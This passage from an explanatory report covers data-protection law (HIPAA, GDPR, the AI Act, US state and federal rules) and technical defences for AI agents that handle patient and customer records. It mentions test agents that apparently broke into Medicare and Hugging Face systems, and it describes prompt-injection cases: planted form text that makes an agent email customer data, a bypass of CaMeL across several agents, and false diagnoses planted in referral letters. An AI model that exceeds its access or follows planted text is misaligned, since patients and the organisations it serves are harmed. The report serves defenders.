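The hospital could also dispute that it "disclosed" anything. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost unencrypted devices containing patient data. The court held that a disclosure requires an affirmative act, and that losing data to a thief isn't one. Emailing records looks more like an affirmative act than losing a laptop, but the hospital could argue that the attacker was the one who acted. No court appears to have decided this question in a case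 involving an agent. The argument wouldn't remove the duty to notify patients, because the breach rule also covers data that someone else acquires or accesses.

### No known enforcement over an agent

There appears to be no public HIPAA penalty or settlement over an AI agent, and no HHS guidance devoted to agents. This absence is weak evidence that HHS sees no problem with agents, because investigations often take years. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) also notes that HHS has been announcing settlements much more slowly over the past year and a half.

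Recent cases concern older problems such as ransomware. In June, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. Jaeger (2026) reports that the hospital group OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 over another ransomware breach. That is about a quarter of the yearly cap for a single provision, and probably a better guide to what a hospital would pay than the theoretical maximum.

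Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that health organisations want HHS to help them govern and evaluate AI tools and to coordinate its AI policy across agencies.

### Health apps outside HIPAA

HIPAA protects a patient's chart while a hospital or its business associate holds it. If the patient has the hospital send a copy to a consumer AI app, HIPAA usually stops applying to that copy, and the hospital isn't responsible for what the app does with it. If the company that runs the app also provides a service to a hospital, HIPAA covers the charts it handles for that hospital.

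Paubox's *AI agents reaching into PHI* cites an International Association of Privacy Professionals analysis that counted five consumer health AI launches between January and March 2026, including ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI. Paubox writes that only privacy policies and state consumer protection law govern the data users give these products. This overlooks the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps outside HIPAA.

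The FTC's rule applies to companies that offer personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and that people manage for themselves. An assistant that combines someone's hospital chart with data from a smartwatch would probably qualify. A general chatbot into which someone pastes one lab result is less likely to. After a breach, the company must notify users within 60 days, and if 500 or more people are affected, it must notify the FTC at the same time. The FTC clarified in 2024 that a breach includes a disclosure the user didn't authorise, even if nobody hacked the company. An app's agent that emailed records to a stranger could trigger the rule.

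The rule fills only part of the gap, because it deals with what happens after a breach. Unlike HIPAA, it does not require risk analysis, unique logins or limiting access to the minimum necessary.

More records are likely to move into such apps. Hellman explains that the revised Privacy Rule requires hospitals to send patients a free electronic copy of their records through the patient's own health app if the records are readily available in that form. From July 19, 2027, hospitals will have 15 days to act on a request instead of 30. Paula Stannard, who heads the Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" that the changes will improve data sharing and care coordination, according to Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*.

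### Why a hospital can't simply refuse access

A hospital that bars all outside AI agents from its records risks violating federal rules against information blocking. These rules prohibit hospitals, developers of certified record software and health information exchanges from unreasonably interfering with lawful access to electronic health information. They concern outsiders with a legitimate claim to the data, such as patients and other providers, and don't require a hospital to use an agent of its own or to let one change charts.

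A hospital can refuse access to patient records for security reasons, but the refusal has to address a specific risk, go no further than necessary and apply consistently. If an app can't prove its identity, the hospital has good grounds to refuse. A blanket ban on anything that uses AI would be much harder to defend, especially if the hospital lets its own vendor's agent read the same records.

The consequences differ by organisation. A software developer or an exchange faces a penalty of up to $1,327,209 per violation, and developers can also lose their certification, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. Hospitals instead face lower Medicare payments, but only if they knew the interference was unreasonable.

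In December 2025, HHS proposed changes to these rules, including one that would have stated expressly that protected access includes automated access by autonomous AI systems. HHS postponed the information-blocking changes in October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). The existing rules don't exclude automated access, so a hospital can't treat the postponement as permission to block agents.

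The rule that HHS did finish in October reduces what hospitals learn about some AI products. Starting in January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users who built the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it worked. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that the new rule ends this requirement, which covered 31 items.

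In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC, the health technology office at HHS, also plans for future FHIR interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions" and names the Model Context Protocol as a standard that could be combined with FHIR. Such interfaces would make it easier for outside agents to change charts as well as read them.

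## Which other privacy and AI laws apply?

In Europe, the main law on leaked records is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects customers' data as well as patients'. A company whose agent leaked 50,000 customers' contact details would normally have to tell a regulator within 72 hours, and could in theory be fined 4% of its turnover. In the US, the company might not have to tell anyone about the same leak, because state breach laws mostly protect more sensitive data such as Social Security numbers. The EU's AI Act adds few obligations for most CRM agents. Courts have not settled how the company, the agent's supplier and the model's developer would share the cost of a leak.

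### Roles and health data under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 to organisations in the EU and to foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there. The UK kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU.

Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that connects an agent to its CRM system is a controller, and the supplier that runs the agent is usually its processor. A hospital and its business associate have a similar relationship under HIPAA, but the GDPR covers every industry. Its definition of personal data includes even a work email address with someone's name in it.

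An agent can bring in new processors without anyone planning it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), explains that if an agent sends personal data to an outside service, such as one for translation, that service becomes a processor. The controller must document these data flows and have a contract with each processor. But if a hospital's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, the insurer is a controller in its own right.

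The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or care by professionals who have a duty of secrecy. A hospital can rely on the second exception when an agent reads a chart to help treat a patient. An ordinary company usually can't, though its CRM system may well contain health data, such as a note in a support case that a customer missed a payment because of chemotherapy.

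### Security and design duties

Controllers and processors must provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and must test it regularly. Controllers must also build data protection into a system's design and ensure that, by default, it uses only the data that each purpose requires. Giving an agent all of an employee's access is hard to reconcile with that default if the agent needs only one customer's record at a time.

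Under the GDPR, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting anything likely to put people at high risk. In it, the controller describes the planned use, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The GDPR requires an assessment for large-scale use of health data, so a hospital that connects an agent to its charts will almost certainly need one. Whether a CRM agent needs one depends on the data and on what the agent is allowed to do.

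In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court held that a leak alone doesn't prove that security was legally inadequate. But it also held that the controller must prove its security was adequate. A company whose agent leaked data would therefore need evidence, such as the results of its own attack tests and its reasons for giving the agent each tool.

### What regulators have said about agents

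The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published its early views on agents in January 2026. It wrote that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. Its examples of poor practice include agents connected to databases they don't need and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the report explicitly isn't guidance, so a company can't treat it as a checklist. In *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO promised to work with developers and deployers through 2026 to clarify what the law requires of them.

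The Spanish guide, published in February 2026, is more specific. It recommends that controllers plan from the start for reversing some of an agent's actions, and it treats an agent's ability to send email as a confidentiality risk in itself. The regulator also considers that adding an agent to an existing process requires a new round of risk management, even if people did the same work before.

The guide also adopts a "Rule of 2", which developers of the Chromium browser first formulated for ordinary software. Unless a person supervises it, an agent may have at most two of these three properties: it takes in uncontrolled content, it can reach sensitive information, and it can act automatically. The AEPD concludes that nobody should allow, for example, an agent that answers email automatically and has unrestricted access to sensitive data. Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent fits that description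 closely.

The Rule of 2 is stricter than Willison's three conditions because it covers any automatic action, including changes to records, not just sending data out. An agent that reads referral letters and updates charts unsupervised would break the rule even if it had no outbound channel. The guide isn't binding, but it calls the rule a minimum, and a company that ignored it would have trouble convincing the Spanish regulator that its security was adequate.

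The EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection regulators, also announced plans to publish joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

### A leak of 50,000 customers' contact details

Suppose a retailer in the EU has an annual turnover of €800 million. An attacker plants text in its enquiry form, and the retailer's CRM agent emails the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 50,000 customers to the attacker. The retailer's security team confirms the leak at noon on Friday, January 15, 2027.

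The retailer has until about noon on Monday to tell the regulator, since the 72 hours include the weekend. It needn't report the leak if it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people, according to GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. That exception wouldn't apply here, because a thief can use a customer list to send convincing fake messages in the retailer's name. The retailer can send an incomplete report at first and add details later.

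If the agent's supplier notices the leak first, it must tell the retailer without undue delay. The retailer's 72-hour deadline normally starts when it learns of the leak.

The retailer must also tell its customers, without undue delay, if the leak puts them at high risk. Contact details alone may not reach that level, but they could if the list also showed what people had bought, or if the company were an addiction clinic. The text reproduced in EdLaw's *Security of processing and breach notification* allows the regulator to disagree with the company's assessment and order it to inform people.

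The duty to report covers more than data theft. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* lists destruction, loss and alteration of data alongside unauthorised disclosure. A hospital whose agent deletes allergy records may have to report the deletion within 72 hours, even if no data left its systems. Hospitals and some technology suppliers may also have to report separately under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

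The fine depends on which provisions the retailer broke. The consolidated text published by Poland's regulator, UODO (2016), sets two maximum fines, each a fixed amount or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows how this affects a company with a turnover of only €50 million.

| Provisions broken | Limit | Maximum at €800 million turnover | Maximum at €50 million turnover |
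|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures, design, impact assessment, breach reporting | €10 million or 2% | €16 million | €10 million |
| Basic principles, rules on health data, people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €32 million | €20 million |

A security failure can fall under both fine limits, because the GDPR has a detailed article on security measures and also makes confidentiality one of its basic principles. The total fine for linked activities can't exceed the limit for the most serious infringement, so the retailer's theoretical maximum is €32 million, or €640 per customer, rather than the €48 million sum of the two limits. If the retailer belongs to a larger group, the limits depend on the group's turnover.

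Actual fines are usually far lower. Regulators have to consider the number of people affected, the type of data, any negligence, and how well the company limited the damage and cooperated. In 2020 the UK regulator fined British Airways £20 million, about 0.16% of its yearly turnover, over a breach that affected more than 400,000 people. The same share of the retailer's turnover would be about €1.3 million.

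Compensation could cost more than the fine. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which outsiders had matched Facebook users' names with their phone numbers. It held that losing control of such data is damage in itself and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. If all 50,000 customers claimed that much, the retailer would owe €5 million. Most people don't sue, though, and those who did would have to show that the retailer had infringed the GDPR.

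The EU may soon relax the reporting duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and within 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025). Under that proposal, the retailer might not have to report the leak at all. The member states agreed their negotiating position, which also has a 96-hour limit, in October 2026. The change isn't yet law (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), and talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

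### Where the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act regulates AI by what people use it for, and its heaviest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Access to a large database doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises support cases, drafts replies, ranks sales leads | Generally no | |
| Assesses whether an individual customer is creditworthy | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
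| Evaluates sales staff, or assigns them work based on their behaviour | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Works as a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Finds records in a chart or books appointments | Generally no | |

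These dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the EU adopted in 2026. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU institutions reached an informal agreement in May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and Parliament approved it in June. The pending changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus.

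The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, ensure that it keeps logs, allow for human oversight, and protect it against inputs designed to manipulate it, which plausibly include prompt injection. The organisation that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee it. None of these duties apply to an ordinary customer service agent, even if an email can easily mislead it. It mainly has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI.

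The classification can change after the purchase. If a company uses a general CRM agent to decide which customers can pay in instalments, the company may take on the developer's duties, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose that the developer didn't intend.

### The European Health Data Space

A newer EU regulation, the European Health Data Space, deals with health records directly. It came into force in March 2025, but most of it applies later. From March 2029, patient summaries and prescriptions should be available across borders, and test results, images and discharge reports should follow in 2031. Makers of EHR systems will have to include standard components for exchanging data and logging access.

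Patients will have a right to know who opened their data and when, so the login an agent uses matters to them as well as to investigators. If the agent works under a physician's identity, the patient will see the physician's name and won't be able to tell that software opened the chart.

The regulation also lets researchers and companies use health data for purposes such as training AI. They need a permit and must work in a secure environment, from which they may take only anonymous results. These controls are much stricter than those most hospitals apply to AI agents.

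### US rules for customer data

The US has no general federal privacy law, so a CRM leak falls under various state and federal rules. All 50 states require companies to notify residents of certain breaches. These laws vary, but they typically apply when a name leaks together with data such as a Social Security number, driver's licence number or bank details, and many also cover medical information. The retailer's 50,000 names, email addresses and phone numbers wouldn't trigger most of them. If the agent had also sent Social Security numbers, the retailer would have to notify the people affected in every state, and those in California within 30 days of discovering the breach.

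California's Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses and protects business contacts as well as consumers, so it covers most CRM data. It doesn't generally apply to patient data that HIPAA already protects. People can sue over a breach if it resulted from a failure to maintain reasonable security and exposed either certain sensitive data or an email address together with a password. They can't sue under this provision if only contact details were exposed. Each person can claim $107 to $799 without proving a loss, which comes to between $5.35 million and $39.95 million for 50,000 Californians.

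The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even where no breach law applies. A company that promises customers their data stays private, then gives it to an agent that anyone can email, could be charged with deception. Poor security can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC may apply this test to data security. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order that lasts 20 years. Non-profit hospitals are mostly outside its jurisdiction.

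Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company with shares on a US stock market must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC has explained that an accident can count as an incident, so an agent's mistake could qualify even without an attacker. A large retailer probably wouldn't consider 50,000 leaked phone numbers material, but a security company that lost its customers' passwords might consider that loss material.

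### Canadian and Australian health privacy duties

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act applied to the hospital in the Otter case. It requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to protect patients' information against unauthorised disclosure. After a breach, the hospital must tell the patients "at the first reasonable opportunity" and report certain breaches to the privacy commissioner. The act sets no deadline in days. The hospital's report reached the commissioner twelve weeks after the meeting. That would be far too late under the GDPR if the hospital had known about the breach from the start, but it is harder to judge under Ontario's wording.

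The commissioner can impose penalties of up to C$500,000 on an organisation. The first penalties, in August 2025, were C$5,000 for a doctor who had misused hospital records to find patients and C$7,500 for the doctor's clinic. The commissioner responded to the Otter breach with a letter, and no penalty for it is publicly known.

Australia's Privacy Act covers federal agencies such as Services Australia, as well as private health care providers of any size. An organisation that suspects a serious breach has 30 days to assess it. If someone has accessed personal information and serious harm is likely, the organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable.

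These duties don't cover the Medicare break-in well. The OpenAI agent isn't known to have reached personal information, so Services Australia probably had nothing it was obliged to report. The scheme also binds the organisation that holds the data, not the one that broke in. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have violated it by staying silent for 84 days, which helps explain why a parliamentary inquiry was discussing mandatory reporting.

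In October 2025 a court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a patient data breach that affected about 223,000 people. It was the first civil penalty under Australia's Privacy Act, and part of it was for assessing and reporting the breach too slowly.

### Who pays

No court appears to have decided yet who must pay when an agent leaks customer or patient records. Under existing law, the organisation that deployed the agent is the easiest to hold responsible, because it chose the agent and has a relationship with the people harmed.

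In the best-known decision on a related question, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. The decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned bad advice, not a leak, but a company would probably fare no better by blaming its AI agent for leaking data by email. From January 2026, a California statute prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

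In the EU, the supplier is liable for compensation only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or disobeyed the controller's lawful instructions. If both companies are partly responsible, UODO's text makes each liable to the victims for the entire damage. The one that pays can then claim back the other's share. Processors, like controllers, have a duty to keep data secure. In March 2025 the UK regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack. This was the regulator's first fine on a processor.

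The outcome is less clear when planted text makes a supplier's agent do something the customer never asked for. The customer could argue that the supplier went beyond its instructions. The supplier could reply that the customer knowingly connected the agent to a public inbox and gave it an email tool. Salesforce and Capsule Security had much the same argument about PipeLeak.

Contracts usually settle such disputes in the supplier's favour. Business software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for settings and permissions, exclude indirect losses, and limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches. If the retailer paid €120,000 a year for its agent and owed its customers €5 million, it could recover at most 2.4% of that under a limit of one year's fees. These limits apply only between the two companies, so they don't bind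 regulators or stop the customers from suing the supplier directly.

The model's developer often has a contract only with the supplier, not with the hospital or retailer, and its terms typically don't guarantee the model's output. If it handles personal data on its servers, it has a processor's duties under the GDPR. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable. They apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, and cover injury and the loss of private data, but not a breach of confidentiality by itself. A patient harmed by a false entry in a chart could therefore have a claim against the developer under these rules, while someone whose chart leaked would have to rely on the GDPR.

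US courts may also hold suppliers and developers liable on other grounds. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, on the theory that the software company had acted on behalf of the employers that used its screening tools. A developer can also face a claim for what its agents did during its own tests, as when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face.

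## Which defences work, and how well?

The most dependable defences restrict which records an agent can open and where it can send data. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if planted text manipulates the model. In most tests, designs that keep planted text from reaching the planning model stop nearly all attacks, but the agent finishes fewer tasks. Human approval and filters are weaker because they depend on a busy employee or another model detecting the attack. None of these defences reliably keeps an agent from repeating a false statement it has read.

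In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defences for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that includes the simulated bank.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from reading | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
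| A model that rewrites what tools return | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| A detector of injected text | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The CaMeL figures come from its developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them. GPT-4o is an old model and the attacks followed one well-known pattern, so comparing the rows is more useful than looking at the exact rates.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

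Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about deliveries might be allowed to read order status and addresses, but not to read payment methods or delete anything. The record system enforces this limit, so the limit holds however persuasive the planted text is.

Running the agent under the employee's permissions is better than using a broad service account, but a physician's permissions may cover most of a hospital's records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving the agent its own identity, tied to the user it works for. The agent gets a token for each task and exchanges it for a short-lived credential for a single resource. It can then reach only what both the employee's role and the task allow.

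Capping the number of records an agent can retrieve limits the damage when every other defence fails. A cap per request is weak on its own, since an agent limited to 20 records at a time can still copy 10,000 customer records in 500 requests. A cap per task or per day prevents this, but it also hinders legitimate bulk work, such as a quarterly report on every account.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, unless the thief also takes the refresh token. They also complicate the response to an attack. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may not cancel tokens it has already passed on, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way, so a security team has to stop the agent and cancel the tokens.

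In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, limiting an agent's tools cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.7% to 6.8% and lowered task completion by about ten percentage points. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) tested rules that check each of an agent's actions and found that they reduced usefulness by an average of 9.33%. The loss was larger where tasks depended on information from untrusted sources, as much of the work in a sales or referral inbox does.

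Access limits would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because it took only data the employee was entitled to read. A cap on data volume could only have reduced how much it took.

### Limits on where data can go

According to Willison (2025), the only reliable protection against theft through planted text is to remove one of its three conditions. A company can restrict the outbound channel by letting its agent email only approved addresses, or only the address already stored for the customer in question. It can also strip outside images and links from the agent's answers.

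Google's Chrome browser has a related rule for its own agent. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a fixed check restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, so the agent can't leak a customer's phone number by writing it into an address.

These rules take few resources to run but are inconvenient. An agent that can write only to known addresses can't answer a new customer, and one that can't include links can't send a tracking page. The list of allowed destinations also needs upkeep, as Salesforce found when researchers bought an expired domain that was still on it.

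Outbound limits can still let an agent send data to an approved recipient who shouldn't receive it. Otter sent its summary only to people on the meeting invitation, so a rule that allowed emails to invitees would have let the message through. Outbound limits also don't stop an agent from changing or deleting a record.

### One healthcare company's agents

Few organisations have described how they secure agents in practice. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how nine agents were secured at a healthcare technology company that serves large hospital networks. Maiti is a vice president at one such company, Commure. The agents could contact services such as GitHub and Slack, which suggests they mostly did development and office work.

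A security check on March 11, 2026, found four serious problems, all involving carelessly stored keys. One agent's settings file contained 12 keys, two agents kept their credentials in files that other programs on the same machine could read, and a cloud key was exposed. The company fixed all four problems that day. Six of the nine machines had no significant problems, but some less serious ones remained open on other machines.

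Maiti's design has four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the rest of the machine.
- A small proxy program holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them. It also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they are and where they go.
- Network rules block every destination that isn't on the agent's list.
- Labels tell the model which text is untrusted.

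Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer, because they are the only one that depends on the model following instructions. The proxy is the most relevant to thefts like those through Drift and Klue, since an attacker who takes over the agent can't steal its keys, but the attacker can still send requests through the proxy while in control of the agent. The network rules also have a gap, because a rule that permits GitHub as a destination allows traffic to public projects as well as private ones.

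The study is weaker evidence than its summary suggests. The full four-layer design was still a "migration target", and the machines in use filtered domain names but had no approved list for each agent. Maiti reports no attack success rates. The summary describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover about five weeks. In the summary, Maiti also claims the design covers all eleven attack patterns from an earlier study, but counts nine in the paper itself, and one of those is helpful behaviour that needs no defence. The paper does show that a company preparing agents for health care can leave the agents' keys exposed, and that ordinary checks find them.

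### CaMeL: keeping the planner away from the data

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design in which the model that decides what to do never reads the emails or records. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

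1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
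4. The interpreter tags the address with its source. Because it came from an email, it is untrusted, and so is anything derived from it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags also record who may read each value.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy that someone wrote in advance checks the tags. If the address belongs to a known contact, the interpreter sends the message. If not, it can block it or ask the user.

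The first three steps come from an earlier design by Willison, and they prevent planted text from adding a step to the plan. But the text could still make the quarantined model return the thief's address as Bob's. The tags and policies in the last two steps are meant to catch that.

With GPT-4o, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 53.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. Their completion rates were close under attack, because planted text also diverted the undefended agent from its tasks. CaMeL completes fewer ordinary tasks mainly because its planner has to write the whole program before seeing any data, so it can't plan for a request like "do what this customer's email asks".

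CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on work that a lead agent divides among specialist agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The reduction can be far larger with cheaper models. In *AutoDojo*, an agent with CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash let through 0.3% of the standard attacks but completed only 28.1% of its tasks. With the same model, a less strict system called DRIFT let through 3.9% of the attacks and completed 66.7% of the tasks.

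Companies also have to write the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that each tool needs its own policy, so an organisation with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They work for a security vendor, but the problem is familiar in access management.

### What happened when others extended CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL. In their demonstration, which used three CaMeL agents, a lead agent requested information on job applicants from a database agent, then instructed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database couldn't change the first two agents' plans, but the lead agent pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the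 applicants' details to an outsider.

The defence multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% is an average across models with very different results: unprotected, GPT-4.1 fell to 36.1% of attacks, Claude Fable 5 to 1.5% and GPT-5.5 to none. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may be due more to the benchmark's attacks than to the model's resistance.

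Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for what might appear on the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could still choose which planned steps the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent had instructions to click.

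Unlike the other results, *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear fall in successful attacks when it adapted a CaMeL-style control and another system, Progent, to agents that work by typing commands. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. The defences probably did poorly because a single command tool can do almost anything, which makes it hard for a policy to separate safe uses from harmful ones. It is much easier to write rules for CRM and EHR tools such as "send email" or "create order".

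CaMeL doesn't protect against false information in what an agent reads. If the user asks for a summary of a referral letter and the letter contains a false diagnosis, the plan runs as intended but the summary is wrong. This attack worked best in Kearns's experiment.

### Use in real products

FIDES, which Microsoft added to its agent-building software in May 2026, is the closest thing to CaMeL in a commercial product. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and blocks a tool call if the labels break that tool's rules. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the agent decide each step as it goes. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model, but a developer can turn off the hiding and rely on the rules alone.

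Labels can also list who may read something, as Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains with an example that involves no attacker. Alex's assistant reads an email with sales figures from Priya, then one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, his name would be in both sets and the software could send the reply without approval. A similar rule could have caught an agent that put one patient's results in another patient's letter.

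FIDES has gaps that matter for customer records. It treats unlabelled sources as trusted and public, so a single forgotten label on a web form would let a stranger's text through as safe. It can also be too strict. Once the agent has read one untrusted item, FIDES treats everything that follows in that run as untrusted, so an agent that opens a web lead might need approval for each later change.

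In Chrome's agent, a second model that never sees the web page checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired this check, which Google includes in Chrome's automatic browsing for businesses. But the check relies on a model's judgment, so it lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

### The Rule of Two

Few companies could build CaMeL themselves. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a design rule that needs no new software. Within each session, an unsupervised agent may combine at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. The rule closely resembles the Spanish data protection regulator's "Rule of 2".

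Meta gives the example of an email assistant. A company could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent's restrictions can sometimes change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

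The rule is easy to check against an agent's design. But it doesn't account for how much sensitive data the agent can reach, and Meta says it doesn't cover mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer. Under the rule, an agent handling a referral inbox would also still need human approval, because it has to read strangers' letters, open charts and reply.

### Human approval

Approval works well when the reviewer sees something plainly odd, such as a customer list addressed to a stranger, but badly when requests arrive all day and nearly all are harmless. CaMeL's developers warn of "user fatigue", which Willison describes as a state in which people say yes to everything. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail, and Microsoft writes that approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance".

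There appears to be no published measurement of how often employees approve an agent's harmful action without reading it, but the concern that they do is plausible. If a clerk approves 80 messages a day and one in 4,000 is malicious, the clerk will see a malicious one about every 50 working days, after thousands of harmless ones.

Better approval prompts should help. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected record and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Asking for approval less often should help too. This is one argument for labels, which let the software interrupt only when an action would break a rule.

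Approval also comes after the agent has read sensitive records. OpenAI notes that refusing a message doesn't undo that, and the data might still leave by another route. In SalesBleed, the browser sent the data while displaying the answer, so the employee had no action to approve.

### Filters, and Salesforce's A2X Guard

Attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting their wording to each one. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is still a failure in security, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

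Filters can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. The detector that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested halved the share completed. Their own filter, a model that removes suspicious passages and keeps the rest, did much better, with no successful attacks and 74.1% of tasks completed. On another benchmark, however, 16.3% of attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are too easy and propose stronger attacks.

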